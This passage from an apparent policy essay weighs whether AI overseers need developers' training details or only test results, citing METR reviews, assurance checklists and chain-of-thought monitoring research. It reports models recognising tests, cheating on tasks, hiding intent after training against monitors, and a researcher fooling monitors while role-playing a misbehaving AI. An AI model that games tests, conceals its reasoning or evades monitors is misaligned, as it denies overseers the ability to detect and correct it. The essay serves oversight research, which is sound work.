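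| Whether a low score reflects refusal or ignorance | The helpful-only version, safety filters off, the chain of thought | No, but it requires better access to the model |
| Whether more effort would bring out more ability | Better prompts, software tools, fine-tuning | No, but it requires better access to the model |
| Whether the released model's safeguards work | Attempts to break them, error rates of the filters | No, but details of the safeguards help |
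| Whether the model saw the test questions in training | New questions, or a search of the training data | Not if the questions are new |
| Whether the model is concealing knowledge | Fine-tuning, inspection of its internals, a record of what the developer filtered out | Possibly in part |
| Whether the next model will be more dangerous | Past results, planned compute, changes in method | Possibly in part |

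Most of the list supports the view that testing is enough. The STREAM standard is weaker evidence for it. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, and their 28-item checklist doesn't include architecture, data mixture or training compute. But one of their aims was to avoid making companies publish proprietary methods, so they had a reason to leave out the training recipe even if it would have been useful. They also warn that the standard covers only how well a company reports its tests, and that nobody should use it directly to judge whether a model is safe.

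Test results can also contain details too dangerous to publish, such as a sample answer about modifying a pathogen. STREAM lets a developer leave such details out if it gives them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as government AI safety institutes. A regulator therefore needs secure ways to receive confidential information even if it never asks for a training recipe.

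### Changing methods and scarce expertise

Developers change their methods faster than legislatures can amend laws. A rule requiring them to report a detail such as the proportion of synthetic text in pretraining might be of little use a year later if most of the new danger came from reinforcement learning. A test of whether the model can help make a weapon would still be relevant. Anthropic makes a version of this argument for its 2025 framework, which it says avoids locking in "specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time".

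The same argument also counts against rules about tests. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) objects to rigid government standards on the grounds that *evaluation* methods go out of date within months. A law can require developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons without much risk of becoming obsolete, but it can't safely specify the test questions. It could likewise require developers to explain their main training choices without setting a fixed list of methods.

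A regulator might also struggle to understand the details it received. Cen and colleagues note that an auditor can run a whole black-box test without much technical skill, whereas an untrained model may be too opaque to help an auditor who lacks that skill. Training code for a frontier model would probably be harder still. This is a good reason not to collect code that nobody will read, but a weaker reason to refuse a plain description of the training stages and rewards, which an overseer could understand without reading code. Good tests also need scarce experts, including virologists to write the questions, and a regulator can hire outside specialists both for testing and for interpreting training details.

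### Whether a model behaves the same way outside a test

The argument's weakest assumption is that a test shows what the model would do when nobody is testing it. Cen and Alur say that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This claim is reasonable for hiring software that scores each application by the same calculation, provided the employer uses the version the auditor tested. It is much too strong for a frontier model that may be able to recognise a test. Cen and Alur seem to see the difficulty, because later in the paper they say that guaranteeing an audit reflects how a system behaves in use is a problem for future work.

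Cen and colleagues compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. Crash tests work because a car cannot respond differently to a staged crash. But Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, so regulators got the wrong answer even though they measured the actual cars. Training might similarly produce an AI model that behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, even if the developer didn't intend it.

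This problem affects some risks more than others. In the biological-weapon example, the novice supplies the bad intention, so the overseer mainly needs to know what the model can do. The test understates the risk if the model performs below its ability. If the concern is that a model will deceive its developer or resist control, the overseer needs to know how it would behave, and good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of that. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators at Apollo Research were concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might have reflected its awareness of being tested.

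People who think tests are enough can reply that the overseer needs better access to the model but still doesn't need the training recipe. A helpful-only version and permission to fine-tune both help the overseer find abilities that the model would otherwise not show. An overseer who can read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words can also estimate how likely some rare answers are without having to find them among thousands of samples. With white-box access, the overseer can alter the model's internal activity and may expose behaviour that no prompt had triggered. Experiments are needed to show how well these methods find deliberately hidden behaviour, but the case for relying on tests is much stronger with them than with black-box tests alone.

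The reply weakens the argument about leaks, because access for testing also carries risks. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and a careless one could leak a record of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can limit these dangers by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Similar precautions could protect a recipe, so the case for withholding it has to be that it adds little to a good test, or that leaking it would do more harm than misuse of the access evaluators already need.

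Charnock and colleagues think information about training is still useful when assessors have access to the model. They propose three levels of access. The highest combines white-box access with the fullest disclosure of training data, and they expect it to give the most accurate assessments. They suggest it for a model far more capable than its predecessors. The lowest is black-box access with a brief outline of the data, which they suggest for minor updates and models that pose little risk.

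## The case that overseers must see how the model was made

If a model can recognise tests and behave better during them, an overseer may learn more from how the developer trained the model than from running many more tests. For example, a training reward that was easy to cheat would give the overseer reason to worry even if the finished model had never cheated in a test.

People who find this argument convincing disagree about who should see the recipe. Some want developers to show it to overseers in confidence. Others want developers to publish nearly all of it, so that any scientist can check the developer's and overseer's conclusions. Publication needs further arguments, because it also gives the information to rivals and hostile states.

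### What auditors can do with training details

Casper and colleagues argue in detail for confidential disclosure. They say outside-the-box information helps auditors design tests, points them to likely faults, and lets them trace a fault to its cause.

Auditors can fine-tune a model to try to bring back an ability that safety training has hidden. Getting the code and settings right can take weeks or months, but an auditor who has the developer's own can skip that work. Casper and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, but it could also change the audit's result, because an auditor who fine-tunes a model badly may fail to bring the ability back and conclude that the model never had it.

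Training details also help an auditor judge whether a developer has fixed a flaw. The developer may have trained the model on the auditor's test cases, so that it passes those tests but still has the underlying fault. An auditor with the fine-tuning data and the weights from before and after the fix could see what the developer changed. An auditor with the pretraining data can also look for poisoning, in which an outsider plants text on the web to corrupt models that train on it.

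Some of their other reasons have less to do with how dangerous a model is. For instance, auditors may need the training data to settle whether a developer broke copyright law. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to take fewer risks if they have to document their choices. Those documents would help an overseer judge the developer's conduct, which Cen and Alur concede black-box tests can't do.

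Casper and colleagues rely on examples here and don't compare auditors who had training details with auditors who lacked them. Later auditing experiments come closer to making that comparison. In most of the examples, auditors need only part of the recipe, such as the fine-tuning settings or the data used in a repair. The examples give little reason to hand over the methods that make training cheaper, which rivals would probably want most.

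They suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises to limit leaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to nuclear sites. Financial auditors, who also see valuable secrets, work under confidentiality clauses and rules against conflicts of interest.

### What has happened since 2024

Casper and colleagues warned that black-box audits might become the permanent standard, because early norms tend to stick and developers have reasons to limit access. Google had claimed in 2021, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. The warning looked right two years later, in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside access to source code, training data and internal test results was still "highly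 limited" and was in practice up to the developer.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats their criticism of black-box testing and cites a 2025 study by Che and colleagues, which suggests that testing outputs alone misses risks. This is a good argument for some kind of deeper access, but an overseer could respond by asking for the weights rather than the recipe.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) ranks technical information as the riskiest kind to share, but warns that even a company's own auditors can't give assurance about individual models without seeing it.

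On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the research nonprofits METR and Transluce. OpenAI says it will give them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, including source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Tests of a finished model can't settle that claim by themselves, because a model that learned to subvert its developers might also have learned to hide it.

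The agreements show that a leading developer thinks it can let outsiders see code and training data at an acceptable risk. Whether this access changes any verdict won't be clear until the assessors report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators. OpenAI also chose the assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says that without a uniform set of rules, the relationship between evaluators and companies is "lopsided".

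### A confidential register of models

A legal duty to disclose would make access less dependent on goodwill. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed that each national government keep a confidential database of frontier models. A developer would have to register a model before releasing it to the public if the model met any of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP
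- the training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes
- the model uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time while running
- training used at least 10²³ FLOP, and the model specialises in a high-risk area such as biological weapons or cyberattacks

The developer would report compute and parameter count to within 10%, and the amount of data to within 5%. It would choose the data types from a list that includes text, video and genetic data. For the architecture, it would state the general type, the number and kinds of layers, and any important departure from standard designs. These details should let an expert distinguish the model from similar ones with different performance, but not rebuild it.

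McKernon and colleagues want the register to include the architecture mainly because the other figures can mislead without it. A smaller model with a more efficient design might outperform a larger one, so a government that knew only their sizes could misjudge which was more capable. They also hope the register would help governments forecast when more dangerous models will arrive. They based their thresholds on size, compute and data as stand-ins for capability because they considered the tests available in 2024 inadequate, and they would replace or supplement these thresholds as tests improve.

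The register would contain much less than the full training recipe. It would have no entry for reward design, so a government could read every file without learning that a developer had rewarded a model for tampering with tests. The proposal's summary lists training data provenance among the register's contents, but the detailed recommendations leave out the data's sources at first, partly to avoid conflict with developers. EU law now requires fuller documentation of both data and training methods.

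McKernon and colleagues would keep almost all of this from the public, who could look up only whether a developer had registered a model. They worry that publishing details such as algorithm design, model size and compute could intensify the race between developers, and that publishing training techniques could contribute to proliferation. They also admit that regulators would struggle to check descriptions of architecture, which gives developers a reason to keep those descriptions vague.

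### Total research transparency

The most ambitious proposal for publication is part of Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released in 2026 with a scenario called AI 2040. In 2024 the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, did not want to force companies to reveal their methods. Plan A is meant for a different situation, in which the United States and China have agreed to jointly regulate and slow frontier AI, and each needs to check that the other is complying.

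Under what the group calls "total research transparency", companies would train frontier models only in data centres that American and Chinese monitors watch. Anyone could see the algorithms, code, documentation and experimental results. Members of the public could also buy computing time in these data centres to experiment on partly trained models. The weights, much of the training data, some of the settings and a little other sensitive information would stay sealed, and not even the developer's researchers could view them directly.

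Capping outgoing data at about one megabyte per second would help protect the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would take about 23 days to send, even using the whole allowance. But a few megabytes of training code could be sent within seconds, so the cap does little to protect methods. The AI Futures Project accepts that almost all algorithms would become public immediately.

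The group compares this with three alternatives:

| Proposal | What the public learns about the research | What stays inside | New frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments | Weights, much of the data, some settings | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments have approved and may have redacted | The rest of the research, except what researchers remember when they go home | Yes |
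| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | The methods, and also the researchers and auditors, who may not leave or send information out | Yes |
| A halt | Little, because large-scale research has stopped | Existing secrets; governments check declarations of compute and inspect sites | No |

In the first three, finished models would still move to separate data centres for public use. Filtered transparency is close to total transparency if the governments redact very little, and close to algorithmic security if they redact nearly everything. Both alternatives are strong forms of confidential disclosure because they give auditors access to the research, so the AI Futures Project has to explain why that would not be enough.

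### Why publish what auditors could see in private?

Its main answer is that a few officials would make bad decisions. They would have to decide whether a developer's safety case is sound, or whether to ban a new architecture, and the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the regulated companies. Officials could show the material to academics and rival companies without publishing it. Rivals would have good reason to point out one another's recklessness, but they would share a bias against rules that bind the whole industry, and the government might choose the wrong academics. If the research were public, anyone could look for flaws in a safety case, and courts and voters could judge whether the regulator was being fair.

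A developer could also secretly train a model to favour the company, a politician or a government, and the model might behave normally until that loyalty mattered. The AI Futures Project says that published training records would leave a paper trail. Auditors working confidentially might be too busy to notice a hidden loyalty, or might share the political bias that the company had trained into the model.

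The group seems too confident that this would nearly eliminate the threat, because a developer could still plant a loyalty through the training data, much of which would stay sealed. But the monitors would record every step of training, and outsiders could experiment on the model, so a developer would be much more likely to get caught than it is now.

The group also argues that companies wouldn't race to develop a method they had to share immediately. Many researchers value a model's chain of thought because people can read it and look for signs of bad intentions. A company might nevertheless develop a model that reasons in "neuralese", internal signals people can't read, because it expects a rival to do so first. If all research were public, the company could see that no rival was trying, and it would gain no lasting advantage by trying itself. If audits were confidential, it might gain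 a lasting advantage, and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was harmless.

This argument is about what companies would build, and it would apply even if overseers learned nothing from the recipe. It also depends on the treaty. If companies can't profit from their discoveries, they'll spend less on both useful and dangerous research. That suits Plan A, which aims to slow progress in algorithms, but a government that wanted rapid progress would see it as a drawback.

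### Not knowing which facts matter

Supporters of wider disclosure also argue that the science is too young for anyone to list the relevant facts in advance. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes this argument about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape or overpower the people meant to direct them. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to do this. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model does what people intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on them.

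Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the enthusiasm for auditors who "verify" safety claims is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for evidence, and publish as much of it as they can.

She had described the problem in July, when Plan A came out. METR had just finished its Frontier Risk Report, for which it sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It had to show in advance how each question related to the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions. METR could ask whether any model had an architecture that allowed neuralese, and all four said no. It could not ask them to describe their training in detail, although the answers might have suggested dangers that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of hers compared this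 to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

This is a strong argument for letting overseers ask open-ended questions. OpenAI's new agreements may not fully solve the problem, because they tie access to what each evaluation needs, which an assessor may not know at the start. But if any fact might turn out to matter, an overseer could demand everything, and an EU regulator would struggle to show that such a demand was "strictly necessary", as the law requires. A sensible compromise would be for overseers to start with a plain account of the whole training process and request more detail where something looked worrying.

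The argument also supports confidential disclosure more directly than publication, because an investigator inside the company could follow up surprises without making them public. The case for publication depends on the further claim that a small group of investigators will miss things, and METR's experience gives some evidence for that. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a few people at METR could discuss all the material. When a wider group of colleagues could discuss the findings, they raised many points that the small group had not considered.

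Cotra's September essay gives three reasons to publish evidence. Companies could learn about one another's safety practices in enough detail to copy them, which they find socially and legally awkward to do in private. Scientists who don't profit from faster progress could help set standards. Readers could tell a tough evaluator from one too friendly to the company.

The essay asks for much less than Plan A, because Cotra accepts that companies will redact intellectual property. METR investigated an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and published its methods and much of its evidence but not its prompts or code. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly proposes that a company publish a review of the evidence about its current and near-future risks. Redwood prefers this to publishing only safety cases,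 which it thinks would be bad for public understanding. Neither proposal requires a company to publish its training recipe.

### Objections to publication

The most serious objection is that a government or company that broke the treaty could read the best algorithms and secretly use them to train a dangerous model. The AI Futures Project concedes this and estimates, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, against 14% under algorithmic security. But it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. It also thinks methods are extremely hard to keep secret from a determined state, because researchers can carry them in their heads. Its main safeguard is for the treaty to prevent companies from developing new algorithmic secrets.

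That protection exists only under the treaty. A company that published its recipe today would give its methods to rivals who were free to improve on them and train larger models. Plan A's case for publication therefore gives little support to a law requiring companies to publish their recipes while the race continues.

Publication could also discourage safety research. A company that has to publish any misbehaviour it finds in its own models may prefer not to look for it. The AI Futures Project lists this among the drawbacks and says that filtered transparency would do better, because only auditors and other companies would see the results. Plan A offers a partial remedy, since outsiders could buy computing time and run the tests that a company might avoid.

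*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a different problem, which is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments over whether to allow a new method. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job from small amounts of data. Researchers around the world see the result at once and begin to argue about whether to allow it. A member of the team behind the plan replied to the post that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even muddling through with open research would be a significant improvement. The critic has a point about the limits of disclosure, since both governments could know every detail of the method and still disagree about whether it was too dangerous.

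Finally, leading companies and much of the US government would probably resist, as the AI Futures Project expects, because companies would lose their most valuable secrets and the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China. When Plan A came out, Cotra found the idea very attractive but called it a very tall order. She expected that overseers would most likely have to settle for a more limited system that relied on outside auditors, some of them working inside the companies.

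## The case for asking only for the training facts that bear on risk

An overseer who can't get the whole recipe has to choose which parts to ask for. Supporters of the middle position think that a few facts about training change what a test result means, and that a developer can state most of them without revealing what makes its training efficient. For example, a developer could state that it never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked. That fact gives an overseer more reason to trust what the model writes before it answers, and it reveals nothing to a rival about how to train a better model for less money. The exact proportions of the data mixture, by contrast, would be valuable to a rival but would rarely change anyone's view of the danger.

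METR took roughly this view in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It wanted developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for managing them, but not everything about their models, because transparency sometimes weakens security.

To interpret a blood-sugar test, a doctor needs to know whether the patient has just eaten, but doesn't need a full account of their diet. An overseer can work in the same way, by working out what must be true of a model's training for a test result to mean what it appears to mean, and then asking the developer whether it is true. The developer's answer is an assurance statement, a specific claim about a model or its training that supports a risk assessment.

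### Why clean reasoning is sometimes poor evidence

The best example concerns the chain of thought. Overseers often have a second model, called a monitor, read a model's chain of thought and flag signs that the first is cheating or hiding an ability. This works well when a task is so hard that the model has to think it through in writing. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August describes tests in which models could answer questions only by using a clue. When a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the written reasoning almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice. In later METR experiments, models worked on a problem in one science while trying to convince a monitor that they were working in another. The monitor usually caught them, largely because they wrote down their plans for fooling it.

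A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the human equivalent of a chain of thought.

How much an overseer can learn from finding nothing wrong in a model's reasoning depends on how the developer trained the model. To use invented figures, suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has learned to deceive its testers. The overseer reads the model's reasoning on many hard tasks and finds nothing wrong. If a deceptive model would reveal its deception nine times out of ten, and an honest model never looks deceptive, this result cuts the chance from 5% to about 0.5%. Now suppose the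 developer had penalised the model during training whenever its reasoning looked deceptive, so that a deceptive model would reveal its deception only one time in ten. The same result would then leave the chance at about 4.5%, and the overseer would have learned almost nothing.

Experiments in 2025 showed that training can have this effect. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), trained an OpenAI reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat. In one version they rewarded only success at the tasks, and in another they also penalised reasoning that a monitor had flagged. A little of this penalty made the model behave better, but with too much, it still cheated at a significant rate and hid its intent from the monitor. METR describes a similar result in its *Progress Report* (2025) for September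 to November. After METR fine-tuned a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, directly against a monitor based on GPT-4o, the model could fool the monitor. Both teams applied the pressure on purpose, so neither result shows how much accidental pressure would have the same effect in an ordinary training run.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and many colleagues from several AI companies and research organisations called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. They asked developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

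Visible misbehaviour can even be reassuring if an overseer knows that the developer did not train against the model's chain of thought. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR took some comfort from the fact that the misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had not trained against the chain of thought. It thought OpenAI would therefore be likely to notice worse tendencies too, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

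A developer can also put training pressure on a model's reasoning indirectly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 against the cheating it had caught. That training might have taught the model to stop cheating, or to cheat carefully without mentioning it. An overseer should therefore ask both whether the developer graded the reasoning and what it did about the cheating it found.

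### When the developer doesn't know

A developer may honestly give a wrong answer about training. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions about Opus 4, and Anthropic replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report as a result, and later published information about how it had dealt with such pressure in Opus 4 and two other models.

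The correction affected one step in the argument but not the verdict. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR only "mostly" agreed, because the model might have learned to leave simple thoughts about misaligned goals out of its written reasoning, especially if training had pushed it that way. METR still judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage to be low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. The argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve, so a more capable model with the same training history might get a different verdict.

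In a December 2025 update to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. But the problem seems to have come up again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot". The two documents may concern different models, so they may not conflict. Even so, an overseer needs more than a general policy. It needs the developer to state whether any reward in the specific model's training depended on the reasoning, how much of the training was affected, and how the developer checked.

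### Reasoning that the model never writes down

A monitor can read only what a model writes. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can do before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division. An architecture that allows neuralese might instead feed its internal signals back into itself many times before writing anything, so the model could work through a long plan without the monitor seeing it.

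An overseer can ask whether a model does long reasoning outside its visible chain of thought without asking for the model's design. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model didn't do an especially large amount of calculation between one visible token and the next. After all four companies in the Frontier Risk Report had said their models didn't use neuralese, METR could state publicly that their most capable models can't carry out long chains of serial reasoning without the chain of thought. A rival can't use that statement to work out how many layers a model has, how they connect or how the company trained them. METR also tested how well models performed on four benchmarks without written reasoning, so it didn't have to rely entirely on the companies' accounts of their architectures.

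The statement rules out long hidden plans, but a model could still hide a short decision, because deciding whether to cheat on a task takes far fewer steps than planning a campaign of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mentions preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 4.5 and other recent frontier models can sometimes evade monitoring with their reasoning turned off. Overseers therefore need tests of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

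### How METR has used developers' statements

METR introduced an "assurance checklist" in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR said OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its capability measurements and monitoring results were not misleading. Readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had been asked to confirm. Lucas Sato of METR said the published report left out some of the checklist's details and wording, along with some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

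In October METR published the full checklist it had given Anthropic, without Anthropic's answers. It contained ten assumptions, including these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- The model had no surprising innovation that METR didn't know about and that would substantially affect its dangerous abilities, such as learning while in use or a scratchpad shared between many copies.
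- No reward had directly encouraged the chain of thought to look understandable or innocent.
- Nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR had enough access and information to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.

The following month METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and published a table pairing its assumptions with summaries of OpenAI's assertions. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and that no direct training pressure had led the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said the abilities METR had measured were in line with the growth in effective training compute. METR sent its questions on 5 November and had answers to the most critical ones by 10 November, so the process need not be slow.

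One row of the table shows how a confidential fact can support a public conclusion. METR estimated how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, measured by how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it with a 50% success rate. METR had shifted its estimate by 60 days to allow for OpenAI using similar models internally before release. OpenAI then gave it confidential information that helped it settle on an upper limit of 20 hours. Readers can see the limit but not the information, so they have to trust METR's judgement that the information supports it.

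METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) extended this approach from single models to whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR a wide range of non-public information and access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the combined public report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements.

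However, the companies had a lot of control over which facts the public saw. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and could leave the exercise silently at any point before approving such information for publication. METR explicitly flagged a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also admitted it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, because its work depends on good relationships with companies.

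METR's March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence on whether training facts change risk judgements. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed its assessment. For example, METR initially saw a significant gap in Anthropic's evidence about whether its reinforcement learning tasks rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for such incentives, and after it privately shared more of the results and described its human checks, METR downgraded the concern to a minor one.

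Another answer had the opposite effect. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because it was similar to Opus 4.5. It then privately told METR how the scale and training had changed between the two. Using this and its own measurements, METR concluded that the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

Neither answer changed METR's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR said that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions overall. It also said that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. On this evidence, training facts affect how far assessors can rely on each part of a risk assessment, but they have not yet reversed any of METR's overall conclusions.

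Training facts that bear on risk may matter more as tests become harder to interpret. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it updated answers on key claims from the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire. METR's own measurement was unreliable because the model tried to cheat. If METR counted every cheating attempt as a failure, the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. If it counted them as successes, the figure rose above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tests. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

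### Which facts also reveal efficiency

The table below covers eight facts about training. The last column applies only if the developer gives a short, specific answer and doesn't hand over the underlying code or data.

| Fact about training | Risk question it helps to answer | What it reveals about efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whether any reward depended on the chain of thought | Is clean reasoning evidence of clean intent? | Almost nothing |
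| Whether the model can reason at length without writing it out | Can a monitor see the model's plans? | Almost nothing if the answer is no; possibly a lot if it is yes |
| Whether test questions or close copies were in the training data | Does a high score show ability or memory? | Almost nothing |
| Whether the developer used the same tests to guide training | Does a pass show good behaviour in general, or only on those tests? | Little |
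| Which dangerous subjects the developer filtered out, and how thoroughly | Does a low score mean that the model lacks the knowledge? | Little, though the filtering method may be valuable |
| Whether rewards favoured cheating or seeking power | What might the model have learned to do when nobody is checking? | Little in summary; the tasks themselves are valuable |
| How much effective compute grew since the last model | Should overseers expect a jump in ability? | A moderate amount, and more if the developer explains the calculation |
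| Whether there are special methods for getting more out of the model | Did the evaluators test it at full strength? | Possibly a lot |

The first four rows of the table best support the middle position, at least when the model has an ordinary architecture. The table omits many details that would help a rival, such as the settings that keep a large training run stable or the code that makes thousands of chips work together efficiently. An overseer would seldom need these details to interpret a test.

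Data filtering is harder, because a vague answer is useless and a very detailed one could be dangerous. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions "rigorous filtering" of training data to maintain quality and mitigate risks, and gives personal information and explicit sexual content as examples of what is filtered. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking contains nearly the same passage. An overseer couldn't tell from either passage whether OpenAI had removed papers on dangerous viruses. A full list of the removed papers would settle that, but it would also show someone with bad intentions what to teach the model. In 2025, METR accepted Anthropic's redaction of technical details about data filtering. The middle level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, which includes an estimate of how much got through the filters, would give the overseer most of what it needs.

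Rewards raise a similar difficulty, since the tasks used in reinforcement learning can be among a developer's most valuable assets. A company could get around this by sharing the results of an analysis, such as Anthropic's scan, without sharing the tasks, but the analysis would have to be good. Anthropic told METR the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, although a basic human check suggested these were no more worrying than the rest. METR also thought Anthropic should reword the instructions for the model doing the scan, and recommended using several different models in case one missed something.

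Compute is a clearer exception to the idea that facts about risk can be separated from facts about efficiency, because in one METR assessment the secrets most useful to METR were close to those most useful to a rival. "Effective compute" adjusts training compute for improvements in method, so a developer can't calculate it without estimating its own compute multipliers. METR needed to know how much effective compute had grown between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 to rule out a dramatic jump in ability. Anthropic gave METR an estimate and later some details of how it had estimated the multipliers. METR thought it appropriate to keep these figures out of the public report, but said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment were this estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

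The hardest case is a new architecture that is both a trade secret and a source of risk. Suppose a developer finds that letting a model reason in neuralese halves the cost of training. If an overseer asks whether the model can reason at length without writing it down, the truthful answer is yes. A rival who learned of that answer might conclude that the idea works, which could be enough to start a race to copy it. If the developer declines to answer, the overseer will probably guess why. This problem didn't arise in METR's exercise because all four companies could give the reassuring answer.

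In that case, the overseer should learn about the architecture in confidence, but it could start with what the design does. It would need to know roughly how many steps the model can take between visible outputs, whether anyone can translate the internal signals into words, and what the developer uses instead of the chain of thought to monitor the model. If the developer claims to have a tool for reading the signals, the overseer may need much more detail to judge whether the tool works. This is consistent with the middle position, because the overseer would be requesting the design to answer a specific question about risk. But it means that developers' most valuable secrets may sometimes be relevant.

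### What an unverified statement is worth

Critics can object that a developer with something to hide will give a false but reassuring answer. METR acknowledged this problem in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: "We have not independently verified these statements". It assumed for its assessment that they were true.

A false statement about training could weaken other evidence that depends on it. METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's work, including its chain of thought, and found no sign that the model had considered deliberately underperforming in a way that would hide its abilities. METR trusted this result partly because OpenAI said it had not directly trained the chain of thought in a way that would discourage the model from discussing such things. If that statement were wrong, the 81 records would lose much of their value as evidence. METR had other evidence, such as the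 model's scores on other benchmarks and its general unreliability on long tasks, and it described its evidence on deliberate underperformance as weak.

Specific statements still have some advantages over silence. A company that says "no reward depended on the chain of thought" has made a claim that its own engineers may know to be false. That is why METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. It had managed only one interview by the time it published its review, and that interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a very light check, but METR could not have made even that check if Anthropic had given only a general assurance that its training was safe.

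When METR asked Anthropic for more detail about training pressure, the company discovered a mistake in its answer and corrected its report. That is a good argument for asking, but the correction also depended on Anthropic looking into the question honestly. A less cooperative company might have repeated its first answer, and METR would have had little way of knowing.

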